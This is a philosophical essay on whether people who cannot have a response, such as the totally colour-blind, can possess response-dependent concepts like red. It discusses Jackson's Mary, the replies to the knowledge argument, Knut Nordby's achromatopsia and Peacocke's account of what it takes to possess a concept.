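# Possessing a Response-Dependent Concept Without Being Able to Have the Response

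## Response-dependent concepts and what it takes to have one

Some concepts seem to apply to things because of how people react to them. A joke is funny if it amuses, a cliff path is frightening if it scares, and many philosophers have thought that colours, and perhaps right and wrong, work in a similar way. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and they raise a puzzle about people who cannot have the reaction. Suppose a woman who has been totally colour-blind from birth points a reliable colour meter at a tomato, reads the word "red" on its screen, and says "That is red." Her statement is true and she has good evidence for it. But she cannot see red, and it is unclear how much she grasps of what people with normal colour vision mean by "red". The same puzzle arises for a scientist who has never felt fear and says that a snake is frightening, for a person without moral feeling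 who says that an act is wrong, and for a computer program that labels acts "wrong" by predicting which ones people will condemn.

### The formula

The usual way to state the tie between concept and reaction is a biconditional, a sentence with "if and only if" in the middle:

x is C if and only if x would produce response R in subjects S under conditions K.

Filled in for red, frightening and wrong, it gives roughly this:

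- x is red if and only if x would look red to people with normal colour vision in ordinary daylight.
- x is frightening if and only if x would make ordinary people afraid when they came across it and saw it for what it was.
- An act is wrong if and only if it would make informed and impartial people indignant when they considered it.

No one would defend these wordings exactly as stated. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) substitutes disapproval for R in the case of wrongness, as a placeholder for some more complex response.

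Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He meant concepts that depend on, or interlock with, our concepts of our own responses under certain conditions, as Yates (2008) reports in the survey *Response-Dependence*. The biconditional linking the concept to the responses must be a priori, meaning that one can know it by reflection. Mere truth isn't enough, because square things look square to most people in good light, yet being square doesn't depend on how things look. The biconditional must also have some content, since anyone can get an a priori formula for "square" by stipulating that square things look square, in conditions good for judging shape by sight, to people good at judging shape by sight. Yates describes a test for this, which is to replace the stipulations with real conditions, such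 as good light, plain view and statistically normal observers. The formula for "square" may still be true, but we could know it only from experience, whereas the formula for "red" plausibly stays a priori. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, bans "whatever it takes" fillings for R, S and K. He also requires that the response essentially involve something mental, which excludes sweating and digesting.

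Crispin Wright developed the idea with judgments in the place of R. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he starts from the dispute in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts, but disagree about whether the gods love the acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. Wright asks the same question about colour and shape. He thinks our best judgments about shape track facts that were already settled, while our best judgments about colour help to settle what counts as red. The best judgments about colour are those made in something like the light of a cloudy summer noon by an attentive person who has normal eyes and is competent with the colour concept. This last requirement matters for the woman with the meter, because it means that Wright's formula assumes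 possession of the concept and so cannot tell us what possession consists in.

Philip Pettit gave a different explanation of why the formula holds. On the dispositional view that Johnston explored, redness is the disposition to look red. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, raises a problem that Johnston himself had noticed. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but it is hard to see how a disposition could cause its own manifestation. Pettit therefore takes "red" to refer to an ordinary physical property, such as a profile of surface reflectances (how much light of each wavelength a surface sends back). Human responses only determine which physical property the word refers to.

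In *Looks as Powers*, Pettit (2003) describes how a child learns "red". She learns to find out whether something is red by looking, or by taking the word of people who have looked. She also learns that looking is mostly reliable, and that when observers disagree, something must explain the disagreement. Her community has already identified many of the causes, such as strange lighting, coloured glasses, and partial or complete colour blindness. Normal conditions are those in which none of these interferes. Speakers can then know, just by reflecting on their own practice, that red things are the ones that look red under normal conditions. The community discounts the colour-blind woman's own looking but lets her rely on the reports of others.

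### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of response-dependence often fail to distinguish three claims. The first, about the property, is that whether a thing is C depends on people's responses. The second, about the concept's content, is that to think of something as C is to think of it as producing the response. The third, about the thinker, is that nobody has the concept without having had the response. Only the third implies that the colour-blind woman lacks the concept, and it does not follow from the other two.

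A substance is hallucinogenic if and only if a sufficient dose would make people hallucinate. The property is a disposition to produce a mental response, and the concept explicitly refers to that response. Yet a toxicologist who has never hallucinated can have the concept, and can grasp it better than most people who take the drugs. She knows which compounds are hallucinogenic and at what dose, and she can explain the word to a student.

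One might reply that she can work out what hallucinating must be like from her ordinary visual experiences and dreams. That may be true, but the reply relies on a premise that the formula does not contain: to think of a response properly, one must have had it or something close to it. Some philosophers hold this about experiences of colour. On their view, the concept of what it is like to see red is a phenomenal concept, which only a person who has had the experience can possess. If we add that premise, the formula for red does exclude the colour-blind woman, because "looks red" appears on its right-hand side and she can't fully understand those words. Her exclusion then depends on the added premise, which needs its own defence.

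The separation also holds in the other direction. Pettit allows that redness may be a physical property of surfaces, and he calls it crazy to suppose that ordinary speakers have the concept of red by having the concept of a red sensation. People just see red and point to it. He says we conceive of red "through" its disposition to look red, not "under" it. We notice tomatoes because they look red to us, but we need never think about how they look. So Pettit rejects the claim about content and does not need the claim about the property. But on his account the experience still plays a large part in how the typical speaker acquires the concept. Yates observes that the a priori link on this account comes from what it takes to possess the concept, not from the nature of the property.

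### Description and acquaintance

Bertrand Russell's distinction between knowledge by description and knowledge by acquaintance helps state what the woman with the meter lacks. A person knows a thing by description when she knows it only as whatever fits some description, as a detective knows "whoever left these footprints" before she has a suspect. She is acquainted with a thing when she is directly aware of it, as people are of their own pains. Johnston quotes Russell's remark in *The Problems of Philosophy* that learning truths about a shade does not make one know the shade itself any better, since "I know the colour perfectly and completely when I see it". The colour-blind woman knows red only by description, as "the property this meter picks out" or "the property that makes tomatoes look the way they look to other people".

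Whether acquaintance gives as much as Russell thought depends on what redness is. Johnston describes eating a juicy apricot on a rough sea-crossing and feeling sick. He took the nausea to be the effect of a power that juicy apricots had over him on rough seas. He argues that he then had nothing more to learn about the nature of that power, though he had plenty to learn about its chemistry and about which other foods had it. If redness were a disposition to look red, then seeing red, and taking the experience as the effect of the disposition, would reveal its nature in the same way. But if redness is a reflectance or some microphysical property of surfaces, then seeing it leaves almost everything about its nature unknown, and a colour-blind physicist with a spectrometer may know more about redness than a painter does. Johnston concludes that we cannot be right both that colours cause our experiences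 of them and that those experiences reveal what colours are, though both beliefs are natural. The colour-blind woman lacks acquaintance with the experience on either theory, but this deprives her of a way of knowing what redness itself is only if the dispositional theory is true.

### Detecting, using a word, possessing and mastering

The meter on its own detects red the way a smoke alarm detects smoke, and nobody credits a smoke alarm with the concept of smoke. Using a word is a different ability, and an easy one, since a child can repeat "inflation" from the news with no idea what it refers to.

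Possessing a concept takes more than either. Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, distinguishes possessing a concept, which is a standing state, from employing it in a particular thought or utterance. A lawyer possesses the concept of a tort while asleep, and may lose it years after leaving the profession. Blaiklock also sets a minimum for possession, on which someone who could recite the definition of torture but kept failing to recognise plain cases of it would not possess the concept. The woman passes this test as long as she has her meter or a sighted friend. She also knows that red is a colour, that nothing is red and green all over, and that blood is red. She has at least deferential possession, meaning that she uses her community's word and relies on others to fix what it applies to. The most extreme form of deference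 is the inverted-commas judgment, in which "wrong" means only "what people call wrong".

Mastery is full grasp of the concept. Philosophers disagree about how close to mastery a thinker must come to have thoughts involving the concept. Greenberg (2000), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that most leading theories of mental content imply that a thinker must fully grasp a concept to have beliefs involving it, though most theorists would make an exception for people who defer to others. Greenberg rejects that implication. If he is right, the woman may believe that the tomato is red, in the full sense of "believe", without having mastered the concept. Since Christopher Peacocke, philosophers have tried to specify exactly what is required by giving possession conditions, statements of what a thinker must be able or disposed to do to have a given concept.

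Acquisition and generation are also easy to confuse. A person acquires a concept when she comes to possess or understand it, and a community generates one when somebody first works it out. Blaiklock's example is sexual harassment, which people suffered through most of history although the concept is only some decades old. He points out that a concept may need people with emotions to generate it, yet someone without emotions could still acquire it afterwards. The same goes for colour. A species of totally colour-blind physicists could measure reflectances as finely as they liked, but they would have little reason to draw a boundary between "red" and "orange". A colour meter works because its makers took that boundary from people who see colours.

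### Sentimentalism

Sentimentalism is the family of views on which moral or evaluative concepts, judgments or properties depend on emotions. On one reading of this dependence, a thing is frightening if it *would produce* fear in the relevant people. On the other, it is frightening if it *merits* fear, or makes fear appropriate. Smith (2024) points out in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* that English suffixes mark the difference, since "fear-inducing" is about causing a response and "blameworthy" is about deserving one. Blaiklock works with the second reading, often called neo-sentimentalism, on which a thing falls under an evaluative concept if and only if it is appropriate to feel the relevant emotion towards it. On this reading emotions can be mistaken, as when someone fears a friendly dog that does not merit fear.

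The choice of formula matters a good deal for moral concepts. Yates imagines that cruelty to animals began overnight to win everyone's moral approval. On the simplest "would produce" reading, cruelty would then be good, but most people think humanity would have got worse. The standard repair ties the formula to people as they actually are, so a later change in them doesn't change which things count as good. Yates reports Peter Railton's objection that this makes some kinds of moral change unintelligible. If future humans who reproduced by cloning stopped caring about biological kinship, we would have to describe them as blind to its value, when they might just have different values that suit their lives.

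The two readings also differ in what a person who lacks the emotion would need to learn. Someone who has never felt fear could find out what *produces* it by surveying people who have, but a survey would not settle what merits fear, since the people surveyed may be cowardly or foolish. For that she would need an independent account of when fear is fitting, such as a theory of danger, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson deny that the fittingness of fear, pride or amusement has any "response-independent" account, and Berker challenges this in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025). If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, a person who has never felt fear has no rule for working out new cases herself. If they are wrong, she might apply "frightening" as well as anyone. She would then have what Blaiklock calls theoretical understanding, which is enough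 to apply the concept correctly, and even to know that fear is appropriate, without ever having felt it.

### Never, cannot and not now

Some ways of lacking a response threaten a person's grasp of the concept more than others. Sighted people in a dark room don't experience red, but no one doubts that they have the concept. Something similar is true of moral and evaluative judgment. In the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that a person who is tired, despairing or apathetic can see all the good there is to be done and have no desire to do it. Stocker is writing about motivation, but the point also applies to feeling, since someone numb with exhaustion can still judge that a cruelty is appalling. Johnston, in "The Authority of Affect", holds that a person who has never been moved by the ways in which things are beautiful or horrific is ignorant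 of those values, but he allows that nobody need be churned up every time, since a cool appraisal may be the fitting response.

Someone who has never had a response may still be able to have it. Mary, the colour scientist in a famous thought experiment, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen red, but she could see it tomorrow. Other people have often had a response but can no longer have it, such as a painter who went blind at forty and still remembers red. The woman with the meter has never had the response and cannot have it.

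Blaiklock's work on emotion suggests why the combination matters. He argues that someone who has never grieved can sometimes understand what grief is like by imagining losing someone she loves, but only because she has felt other emotions and can build on them. A creature that had never felt anything would have nothing to build on. A totally colour-blind person is closer to that creature's position than to the first person's. Someone who has seen orange and purple might imagine red as lying between them, but the woman with the meter has only lighter and darker to start from.

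## Mary, the colour scientist in a black-and-white room

Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional scientist, knows more about colour vision than anyone alive. Unlike the woman with the colour meter, she has normal eyes. She has missed only the experience of colour, so if that experience matters to having the concept, her case should show it.

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagines Mary, a scientist who has to study the world from inside a black-and-white room, on a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system then controls the throat and lungs to produce the sentence "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room, or somebody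 gives her a colour television. Jackson thinks it obvious that she then learns something about the world and about how people see it.

Mary was the second character in that paper, after Fred, who sees two colours in ripe tomatoes where everyone else sees one. He sorts the tomatoes into two groups, and sorts them the same way again after someone blindfolds him and shuffles the tomatoes. He calls the colours red1 and red2, and says they are as different from each other as yellow is from blue. Jackson argues that we could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour was like, just as Mary in her room doesn't know what the colours we see are like. If surgeons then offered to give us eyes like Fred's, we would expect to find out.

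### Jackson's argument, and the question here

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the claim that the actual world is entirely physical. If physicalism is true, a person who knows every physical fact knows every fact. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, follows Martine Nida-Rümelin in breaking the argument into small steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
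2. So she knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
3. There is some knowledge about human colour vision that she cannot have until her release.
4. So there are facts about human colour vision that she cannot know until her release.
5. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

A few philosophers dispute step 1. Skokowski (2017), in *Temperature, Color and the Brain*, argues that colours are physical properties of things outside the room, so Mary lacks some physical knowledge while she is locked in. Most critics accept that she gains some kind of knowledge but deny that step 4 follows.

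Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, insists that Mary's discovery is about other people. Before her release there were no facts about her own experience of red, so a physicalist can agree that she learns some later. But other people's experiences had a feature all along that was conspicuous to them and unknown to her, and this is the problem for physicalism. The argument doesn't depend on the limits of imagination either. Even if a gifted enough Mary could have imagined red, Jackson argues, she would not have *known* what seeing it was like, and people fall back on imagination only when they lack knowledge.

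Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that Mary's change from not knowing to knowing what red is like has purely physical causes, and that nobody should hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. He concludes that what she learns can't go beyond the physical. He also explains the intuition that misled him. We usually have to collate a lot of information to learn how things are related, such as whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the season. On the theory of experience he now favours, an experience of red gives us complicated relational information at a glance, so it seems to reveal some simple extra quality.

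Setting aside whether physicalism is true, the question is whether Mary had the concept *red*, which applies to tomatoes, or the concept *experience of red*, which applies to what goes on in people who look at them. Her claim to the first looks strong, because with a spectrometer she could sort objects into red and not red as reliably as anyone. Her claim to the second is more doubtful, and on some accounts of *red* that doubt would extend to the first, as it did for the woman with the meter. Jackson's premises don't mention concepts, but the replies to him bear on which concepts Mary had, because each reply is an account of what she was missing.

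### What she gained

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow answered that Mary gains abilities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) concedes that no lesson in physics or physiology will teach you what Vegemite, a yeast-based spread, tastes like. But he denies that tasting it gives you information, because information rules out possibilities that were open before, and tasting Vegemite rules out none. Instead, you become able to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict by imagining it whether you would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising. He holds that knowing what an experience is like consists in having these abilities, which lessons don't impart.

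Lewis compares us to a machine with two faculties. It can store what people tell it and reason from that. It can also make a template of any pattern in front of it and use the template to spot the same pattern later. Such a machine need not also be able to turn stored descriptions into templates, so it may hold a complete description of a pattern and have no template for it. When someone shows it the pattern, it gains an ability but no information. Mary in her room would be like this machine before anyone has shown it the pattern.

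Jackson replied with a story in which Mary, while still in the room, hears a lecture on scepticism about other minds. When she gets out and sees a tomato, she thinks that she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Jackson argues that she can't be wavering about her abilities, since those stay the same throughout. She seems to be wavering about whether she has learned a fact about other people.

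The objection is good, though not decisive. Lewis could say that Mary already knew every physical respect in which other people's brains resemble hers, and that she has no possibilities about them left to rule out. But she does seem to be having a new thought, something like "their experiences are like *this*", and a purely know-how account has to explain where it came from. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, observes that nearly everyone takes Lewis to exclude any new knowledge that something is the case, because they miss the special sense he gave to "information". If so, Lewis may be able to allow her a new thought as long as it rules nothing out. Precise shades raise a separate difficulty, since someone looking at one square of a paint chart knows what that shade is like, but a minute later may be unable to pick it out from its neighbours or call it to mind.

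The ability reply does not settle whether Mary had the concept of red. It implies that she had all the information about red but could not imagine it or recognise it by eye, so the answer depends on whether these abilities are possession conditions for the concept.

Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary gains acquaintance. On this view, knowing what an experience is like means being familiar with its felt quality, which requires having the experience. Mary knew all the facts about experiences of red but had never had one. Paul Churchland had similarly objected that Jackson's argument shifts between two senses of "knows about", which might be called knowledge by description and knowledge by acquaintance. Jackson answered that his argument depends on whether Mary knew everything there was to know beforehand, whatever kind of knowledge that involves.

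Jackson's emphasis on other people also raises a problem for this reply. Mary does not learn anything about other people's experiences just by being acquainted with her own, yet she seems to have learned something about them. *Knowing What It Is Like* explores the underlying tension between two plausible claims. The first is that one can't know what an experience is like without having had it. The second is that anyone who knows this knows an answer to the question "What is it like?" Acquaintance fits the first claim well, but being acquainted with something is not the same as knowing the answer to a question about it.

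Howell (2007) argues that the other main replies to Jackson reduce to the acquaintance reply, and that anyone who gives that reply concedes the main premise of a similar argument against objectivism. Objectivism is roughly the view that a complete objective description of the world would give us a complete understanding of it. Physicalism might survive, but there would still be something that Mary could not get from any description.

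As with abilities, this need not mean that Mary lacked a concept. Historians have the concept of Napoleon without having met him. If experiences of red are like Napoleon in this respect, Mary could think about them from inside her room.

The reply that does make concepts central comes from Brian Loar and others. They say that Mary gains a new concept, and with it a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Ball explains this with a pair of names. Someone can believe that Mark Twain was a writer without believing that Samuel Clemens was, though the same fact makes both beliefs true. Now suppose that people have two concepts of red experience: RED, which Mary can get from a textbook, and REDp, a phenomenal concept that she can get only by having the experience. In her room she knows that tomatoes cause experiences of RED. Outside, she learns that they cause experiences of REDp. Step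 3 is true because she has a new belief, but step 4 doesn't follow because the belief is about an old fact. On Loar's account, the new concept depends on an ability to recognise the experience. On another account, which Ned Block defends, a person uses the experience itself as a sample, somewhat as one quotes a word.

Jackson had considered a simpler version of this idea. A person can know that a is F and that a is b, yet fail to conclude that b is F because she hasn't followed the consequences through. He found it hard to believe that Mary's ignorance was of that sort, since on leaving the room she won't say that she could have worked it all out with a little more logic. Loar's side can agree, because logic can't help a thinker who lacks a concept she needs to state the conclusion. But then the whole reply depends on the claim that there was such a concept and that Mary lacked it.

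### Whether she had the concept already

Ball denies the claim, and he thinks that Jackson's original argument also depends on it. Suppose there is something that Mary could not know in her room. Either she could have the thought but not know it to be true, or she could not have the thought at all. Ball illustrates the first possibility with Nida-Rümelin's case of Marianna, who is just like Mary except that on leaving her room she first enters an empty one with random splashes of paint on the walls, without being told which colour is which. She can attend to what she is seeing and wonder whether *this* is what seeing red is like, a question Mary could not ask. But Marianna fails to know the answer only because she lacks some physical information, such as which wavelengths the paint reflects, and with that information she could work it out. So her ignorance does not threaten physicalism. Jackson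 needs a Mary who cannot even have the thought, and Ball argues that this helps Jackson only if the explanation is that she lacks a concept.

Marianna's case also shows that having the experience does not automatically connect it to the word "red". Ball quotes Gilbert Harman's view that a person has the full concept of red only if seeing something red leads her naturally and immediately to think of it as red. Marianna has seen red but would fail that test, and so would Mary if the first red thing she saw were a patch of paint.

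Ball's case against phenomenal concepts starts from an example about arthritis, which Tyler Burge published in 1979 and Alter retells in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*. A man thinks he has developed arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts that he was wrong. He seems to have had a false belief about arthritis. Before the correction, the two could also have agreed that he had arthritis in his ankles, which requires a shared concept. He understood the disease poorly, but he had picked up a public word and was willing to let doctors say what it applied to. This is the model case of deferential possession. Similarly, Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet could believe that there were elms in the park. Social externalism, the view behind such examples, holds that the concepts a person has can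 depend on her relations to her linguistic community as well as on what is in her head.

The same reasoning applies to Mary. She might agree with people outside the room that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. To agree, she must have that thought, and therefore the concepts in it. She acquired them by learning the words, as the patient acquired the concept *arthritis*. Michael Tye wrote in 1995 that nobody can have a phenomenal concept without having had the experience, but in 2009 he argued much as Ball does. If they are right, there are no phenomenal concepts in the sense that Loar's reply requires, because people can acquire any concept of colour experience from others without having had the experience.

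We can use Fred's colours to check how Mary's position feels from the inside. Anyone who has read about Fred can wonder whether red1 looks warmer than red2, and could find out by asking him. On Ball's view, that reader already has Fred's concept of red1. I suspect most people will accept this and still feel that they are missing something.

There are a few ways to resist. Alter suggests in passing that Mary's lectures may be in the language of completed physics, which might have no words for colour experiences, and that adding such words could give her information that physicalists deny exists. A defender of phenomenal concepts can also say that Mary had the public concept and later acquired a further one, which she forms by attending to her own experience and which the word "red" does not express. Ball assumes that we should count concepts in a way that broadly fits our ordinary reports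 of what people believe, and those reports do not obviously distinguish the two concepts. Someone who rejects that assumption can keep the further concept, but needs another account of when two people share a concept.

Alter grants for the sake of argument that possessing a concept does not require experience, but claims that mastering it does. Joe has heard of atoms and molecules but couldn't begin to explain what they are, while Josie is an expert chemist. Both may know that water is H2O, but only Josie has mastered the concepts involved. Similarly, Mary in her room could know many truths about seeing red without having mastered the concepts in them. When she gets out, her mastery rises to roughly that of ordinary people who see colours. Alter treats mastery as a matter of degree, and does not require that she stop deferring to others or never make a mistake.

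In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball answers that Mary gains more than a firmer grip on something she already knew. The patient knew that arthritis is painful before he saw his doctor. Afterwards he understood arthritis better, but nobody would say that he then *discovered* that it is painful. Nor could Putnam discover that elms are trees by taking a botany class. Yet it is natural for Mary to say that she never knew what seeing red was like and now she does, which would be a strange thing to say if she had already known and had only come to understand it better.

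Ball's larger complaint is that the word "mastery" covers many different things. Mastering the piano takes speed, a feel for phrasing, some grasp of harmony, the ability to improvise, and more, so if you hear that a concert went badly because the pianist had not mastered the instrument, you still don't know what went wrong. Mastering a concept can likewise involve true beliefs, recognising examples, judging imaginary cases, reasoning well, links to one's community, and having had certain experiences. Alter had pointed out that someone who has merely heard of prime numbers won't be able to prove that there are infinitely many. Ball replies that someone who wrongly counts 1 as a prime also has an imperfect grasp of the concept, yet can follow the proof. So we can't tell what a person is unable to do just from the claim that she lacks mastery. Ball accepts that Mary is not ideally placed with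 respect to the concept of red, but he thinks this leaves open whether she gains facts, abilities, acquaintance, or none of these.

I think Ball has the better argument about explanation, since "she gained mastery" tells us nothing until we say what mastery involves. But his own list shows what it involves. He says that mastering the concept of red includes being able to imagine seeing red things. Mary can't do that, and she can't tell with her unaided eye which things are red. She can do almost everything else on the list better than the people outside. The man with arthritis had false beliefs and needed an expert to correct them, whereas Mary is the expert. If she and a painter disagreed about which of two cloths was redder in daylight, her instruments might well settle it. She has to defer to others only about what it is like to see the cloths.

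The dispute over possession is therefore partly about how much to include in the meaning of the word "concept". Ball notes that in 1989 Mark Crimmins drew a distinction like Alter's between having an idea of red and having the concept, and held that a blind person can have the first without the second. Mary has only the idea on Crimmins's usage and has the concept on Ball's, but both can agree about what she is able to do.

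| Position | What Mary had before her release | What she gained |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge argument | All the physical facts | Knowledge of non-physical facts about other people's experiences |
| Ability reply | All the information | The ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of red |
| Acquaintance reply | All the facts | Familiarity with the experience |
| New-concept reply | All the facts, and a textbook concept of red | A phenomenal concept, and so a new belief about an old fact |
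| Social externalism | Every colour concept, through the public language | No new concept; perhaps abilities or acquaintance |
| Mastery reply | Every colour concept, without mastery | Mastery of the concepts she already had |

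## A totally colour-blind vision scientist

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born in Oslo in 1942, never saw a colour. He had complete achromatopsia, an inherited condition in which the retina has few or none of the cones needed for colour vision. He saw with his rods, the cells that other people rely on at night. His brother and sister had the same condition. Philosophers had already imagined several scholars with similar gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* mentions Howard Robinson's deaf scientist, who knows everything about the physical processes of hearing. Nordby was a real person, and unlike Mary he could not see red by leaving a room. His life shows in detail how someone who has never seen red gets by with the word "red", though it doesn't test Jackson's argument, because he didn't know every physical fact about colour vision.

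### Living among colours

In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, Nordby recalls sorting his coloured playing blocks as a small child. In daylight he usually put the red ones with the black and the green ones with the blue, and he tended to give yellow and white a separate pile each. Under electric light he sometimes separated red from black. With crayons he happily coloured the sky pink and the leaves orange, and people corrected him so often that he gave up colouring.

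People also found it funny to make him name the colours of scarves, ties and tartans. In self-defence he memorised the colours of his clothes and of the things around him, and he worked out rules for the rest. Glass that looked very dark to him was usually cobalt blue, and glass that looked a little lighter was usually bottle green. He fooled some people into thinking that he had colour vision. A friend of the family wrongly concluded that his parents had never taught him the names of the colours, and she tried in vain to teach him herself. He already knew the names but couldn't tell the hues apart.

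At school his teacher put up cards with red vowels and black consonants, and he could see no difference. Early one autumn morning, when the lamps were on, the vowels turned dark grey. From then on he used changes of light to tell some colours apart by their shades of grey. When he was about fourteen he looked at a patterned tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and saw the pattern turn nearly white. This led him to more or less the idea of a colour meter: strips of coloured filter along the top of his glasses, which would let him name any colour without asking anybody. He never had the means to make them.

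As an adult he told traffic lights by their position, read the labels on paint tins and would never buy a tie on his own. In the laboratory he once suspected that he could detect differences in hue, because lights of different hues seemed to lie at slightly different distances. His colleagues Bjørn and Ulf Stabell spent the rest of the day testing this. They changed the hue, or only pretended to, while he tried every trick he could think of. Once they had removed the other cues, his guesses were no better than chance.

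Nordby had a thorough knowledge of the physics of colour and of the receptors in the eye, but "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Art history had taught him what colours have meant to people, and that didn't help either. His later essay, "What Is This Thing You Call Color" (2007), asks whether someone with no colour vision can know about colour. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, it examines the thought experiment behind Jackson's argument from a vision scientist's point of view.

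His testimony is good evidence that theory didn't give him the experience of colour, or any way of imagining it, but weaker evidence that he didn't understand "the true nature of colours". As with the woman with the meter, that depends on whether redness is a disposition to look red or a physical property of surfaces, and Nordby was in no position to say which it is.

### Peacocke's condition

The best case for saying that Nordby lacked the ordinary concept of red comes from Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992). "Unpacking a dog", Jerry Fodor's review of the book in the *London Review of Books*, quotes its guiding principle, that a correct account of what it is to grasp a concept determines everything about the concept's nature. Peacocke's model case is "and". A thinker has this concept if she finds certain inferences "primitively compelling" because of their form, such as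 the step from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". "Primitively" means that she doesn't reach the conclusion through a further belief about how the word works.

In the case of red, an experience takes the place of the premise. Put informally, the condition has two clauses:

- *Seen things.* When she sees something, and her experience presents it in the way that red things normally look, she is disposed to judge "that is red", as long as she takes the conditions to be normal and her eyes to be working. She must be disposed to judge this *because* the thing is presented to her in that way.
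- *Unseen things.* When she is not seeing a thing in that way, she is disposed to judge that it is red if she takes it to have the physical property that normally causes such experiences.

The clause about unseen things is there because we don't think a tomato loses its colour when we shut the refrigerator door. Someone who called things red only while looking at them would have a different, much odder concept. The two clauses give one standard, which a thinker applies directly to things she sees and indirectly to things she doesn't.

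The word "because" in the clause about seen things excludes Nordby's memorised shirts. At five, he nearly convinced his parents that he could read by reciting a picture book he had memorised while his eyes followed the lines. Then he turned two pages at once and carried on with the wrong text. Until then his words had matched the page, but the page was not his reason for saying them. Similarly, when he looked at his own shirt and called it red, he was correct, but his reason was something he had heard and remembered.

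Having the experience isn't enough either. A blog post, *Phenomenal Knowledge and The Knowledge Argument* (2009), describes a version of Mary who has colour experience but names colours by reading a machine's output, and never bothers to notice how its data match what she sees. She might use "red" and "blue" more consistently than other people, but she still fails Peacocke's condition if she isn't inclined to judge colours by how things look.

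Nordby lacked the disposition to identify red things by sight, as well as the occasion to use it. One might object that he never had an experience of red, so nobody can say what he was disposed to do when he had one. But sighted people in a dark cellar aren't having one either, and if someone turns on the light, they will say which of the bottles are red. If surgeons had somehow given Nordby working cones, the first red thing he saw would only have looked strange, and he would have had to ask someone what colour it was, like Marianna in the room with the splashes of paint. Nordby contrasts himself with the artist Jonathan I., who lost all his colour vision after a concussion and complained that colours now looked dirty or washed out, which Nordby never found. Jonathan I. presumably still had the disposition, though his injury had taken away every chance to exercise it.

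The clause about unseen things is easier for Nordby. He could judge that a tomato in a closed refrigerator had the kind of surface that causes experiences of red in other people, and he could have said more about that surface than they could. But he knew the experience only by description, as the one that people with cones have in front of tomatoes. For a person with colour vision, this clause extends a standard that she already uses by looking. Nordby could use the clause, but he had no such standard for it to extend.

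### The expert with an instrument

The woman with the colour meter is in the same position at first. She reads the screen, remembers that the meter is reliable, and concludes that the tomato is red. After thirty years, though, she may glance at the screen and think "red" without inferring it, as a fluent reader sees a word without spelling it out. So the speed and ease of her judgment can't distinguish her from people with colour vision.

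Peacocke's defenders can instead point out that she is entitled to trust the screen only because she believes its makers matched the labels to what sighted people call red. If she learned that they had swapped two labels, she would take back thirty years of judgments. A sighted person needs no such belief, because she judges the tomato's colour by how it looks and not by a label someone else assigned.

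That answer requires a sharp line between judgments that belong to having the concept and judgments that rest on beliefs about the world, and *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) argues that this line is dubious. Sighted people also hold many beliefs about colour, for instance that daylight is a good light to judge it by, and will withdraw a judgment when they learn that a lamp was tinted. There does seem to be a difference of degree, since the woman depends on the makers of her meter for the whole connection between the signal and the word, while sighted people use their background beliefs mainly to set aside bad cases. It is harder to show a difference of kind.

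An instrument could also be much more like a sense. Shulman (2017) describes the artist Neil Harbisson, who has achromatopsia and had an antenna implanted in his skull. Suppose that such a device gave its wearer a distinct sensation for each colour from early childhood, and that he learned "red" by pointing at things like everybody else. He would not have to think about its makers. He would find "that is red" compelling of a tomato because it gave him *that* sensation. He would then satisfy a condition of exactly the same form as Peacocke's, with another sensation in place of the visual one.

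### A missing concept, or a different one

On Peacocke's theory, the wearer of such a device has a concept, but not the ordinary one. Peacocke holds that two concepts are different if a person can reasonably accept that something falls under one and wonder whether it falls under the other. The concept of a circle that we use when we see that a plate is round therefore differs from the geometer's concept of a set of points in a plane at equal distance from a given point. In the same way, someone could feel the sensation from the device and wonder whether the thing would look red to a sighted person. If the device works well, the two concepts pick out the same colour.

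So Nordby had a concept of red too, something like "the property that makes things look a certain way to people with cones". The theory implies that this is not the concept colour-sighted people express with "red". It does not imply that his beliefs about red things were false or about something else.

However, Nordby and his colleagues seemed to be talking about the same thing in the same terms. He and his friends used colour names with each other because it made communication easier for him. If somebody asked him for the red book, he could find it when the others on the shelf were light, though the word didn't help him when they were dark. If he had called a red block black, as his childhood sorting suggests he might, a friend with normal colour vision would have contradicted him, and he would have accepted the correction. Such a contradiction seems to require a concept that both people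 share, and Ball reasoned the same way about Mary. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* makes the related complaint that Peacocke's conditions violate the publicity constraint, roughly the principle that different people must be able to have the same concept.

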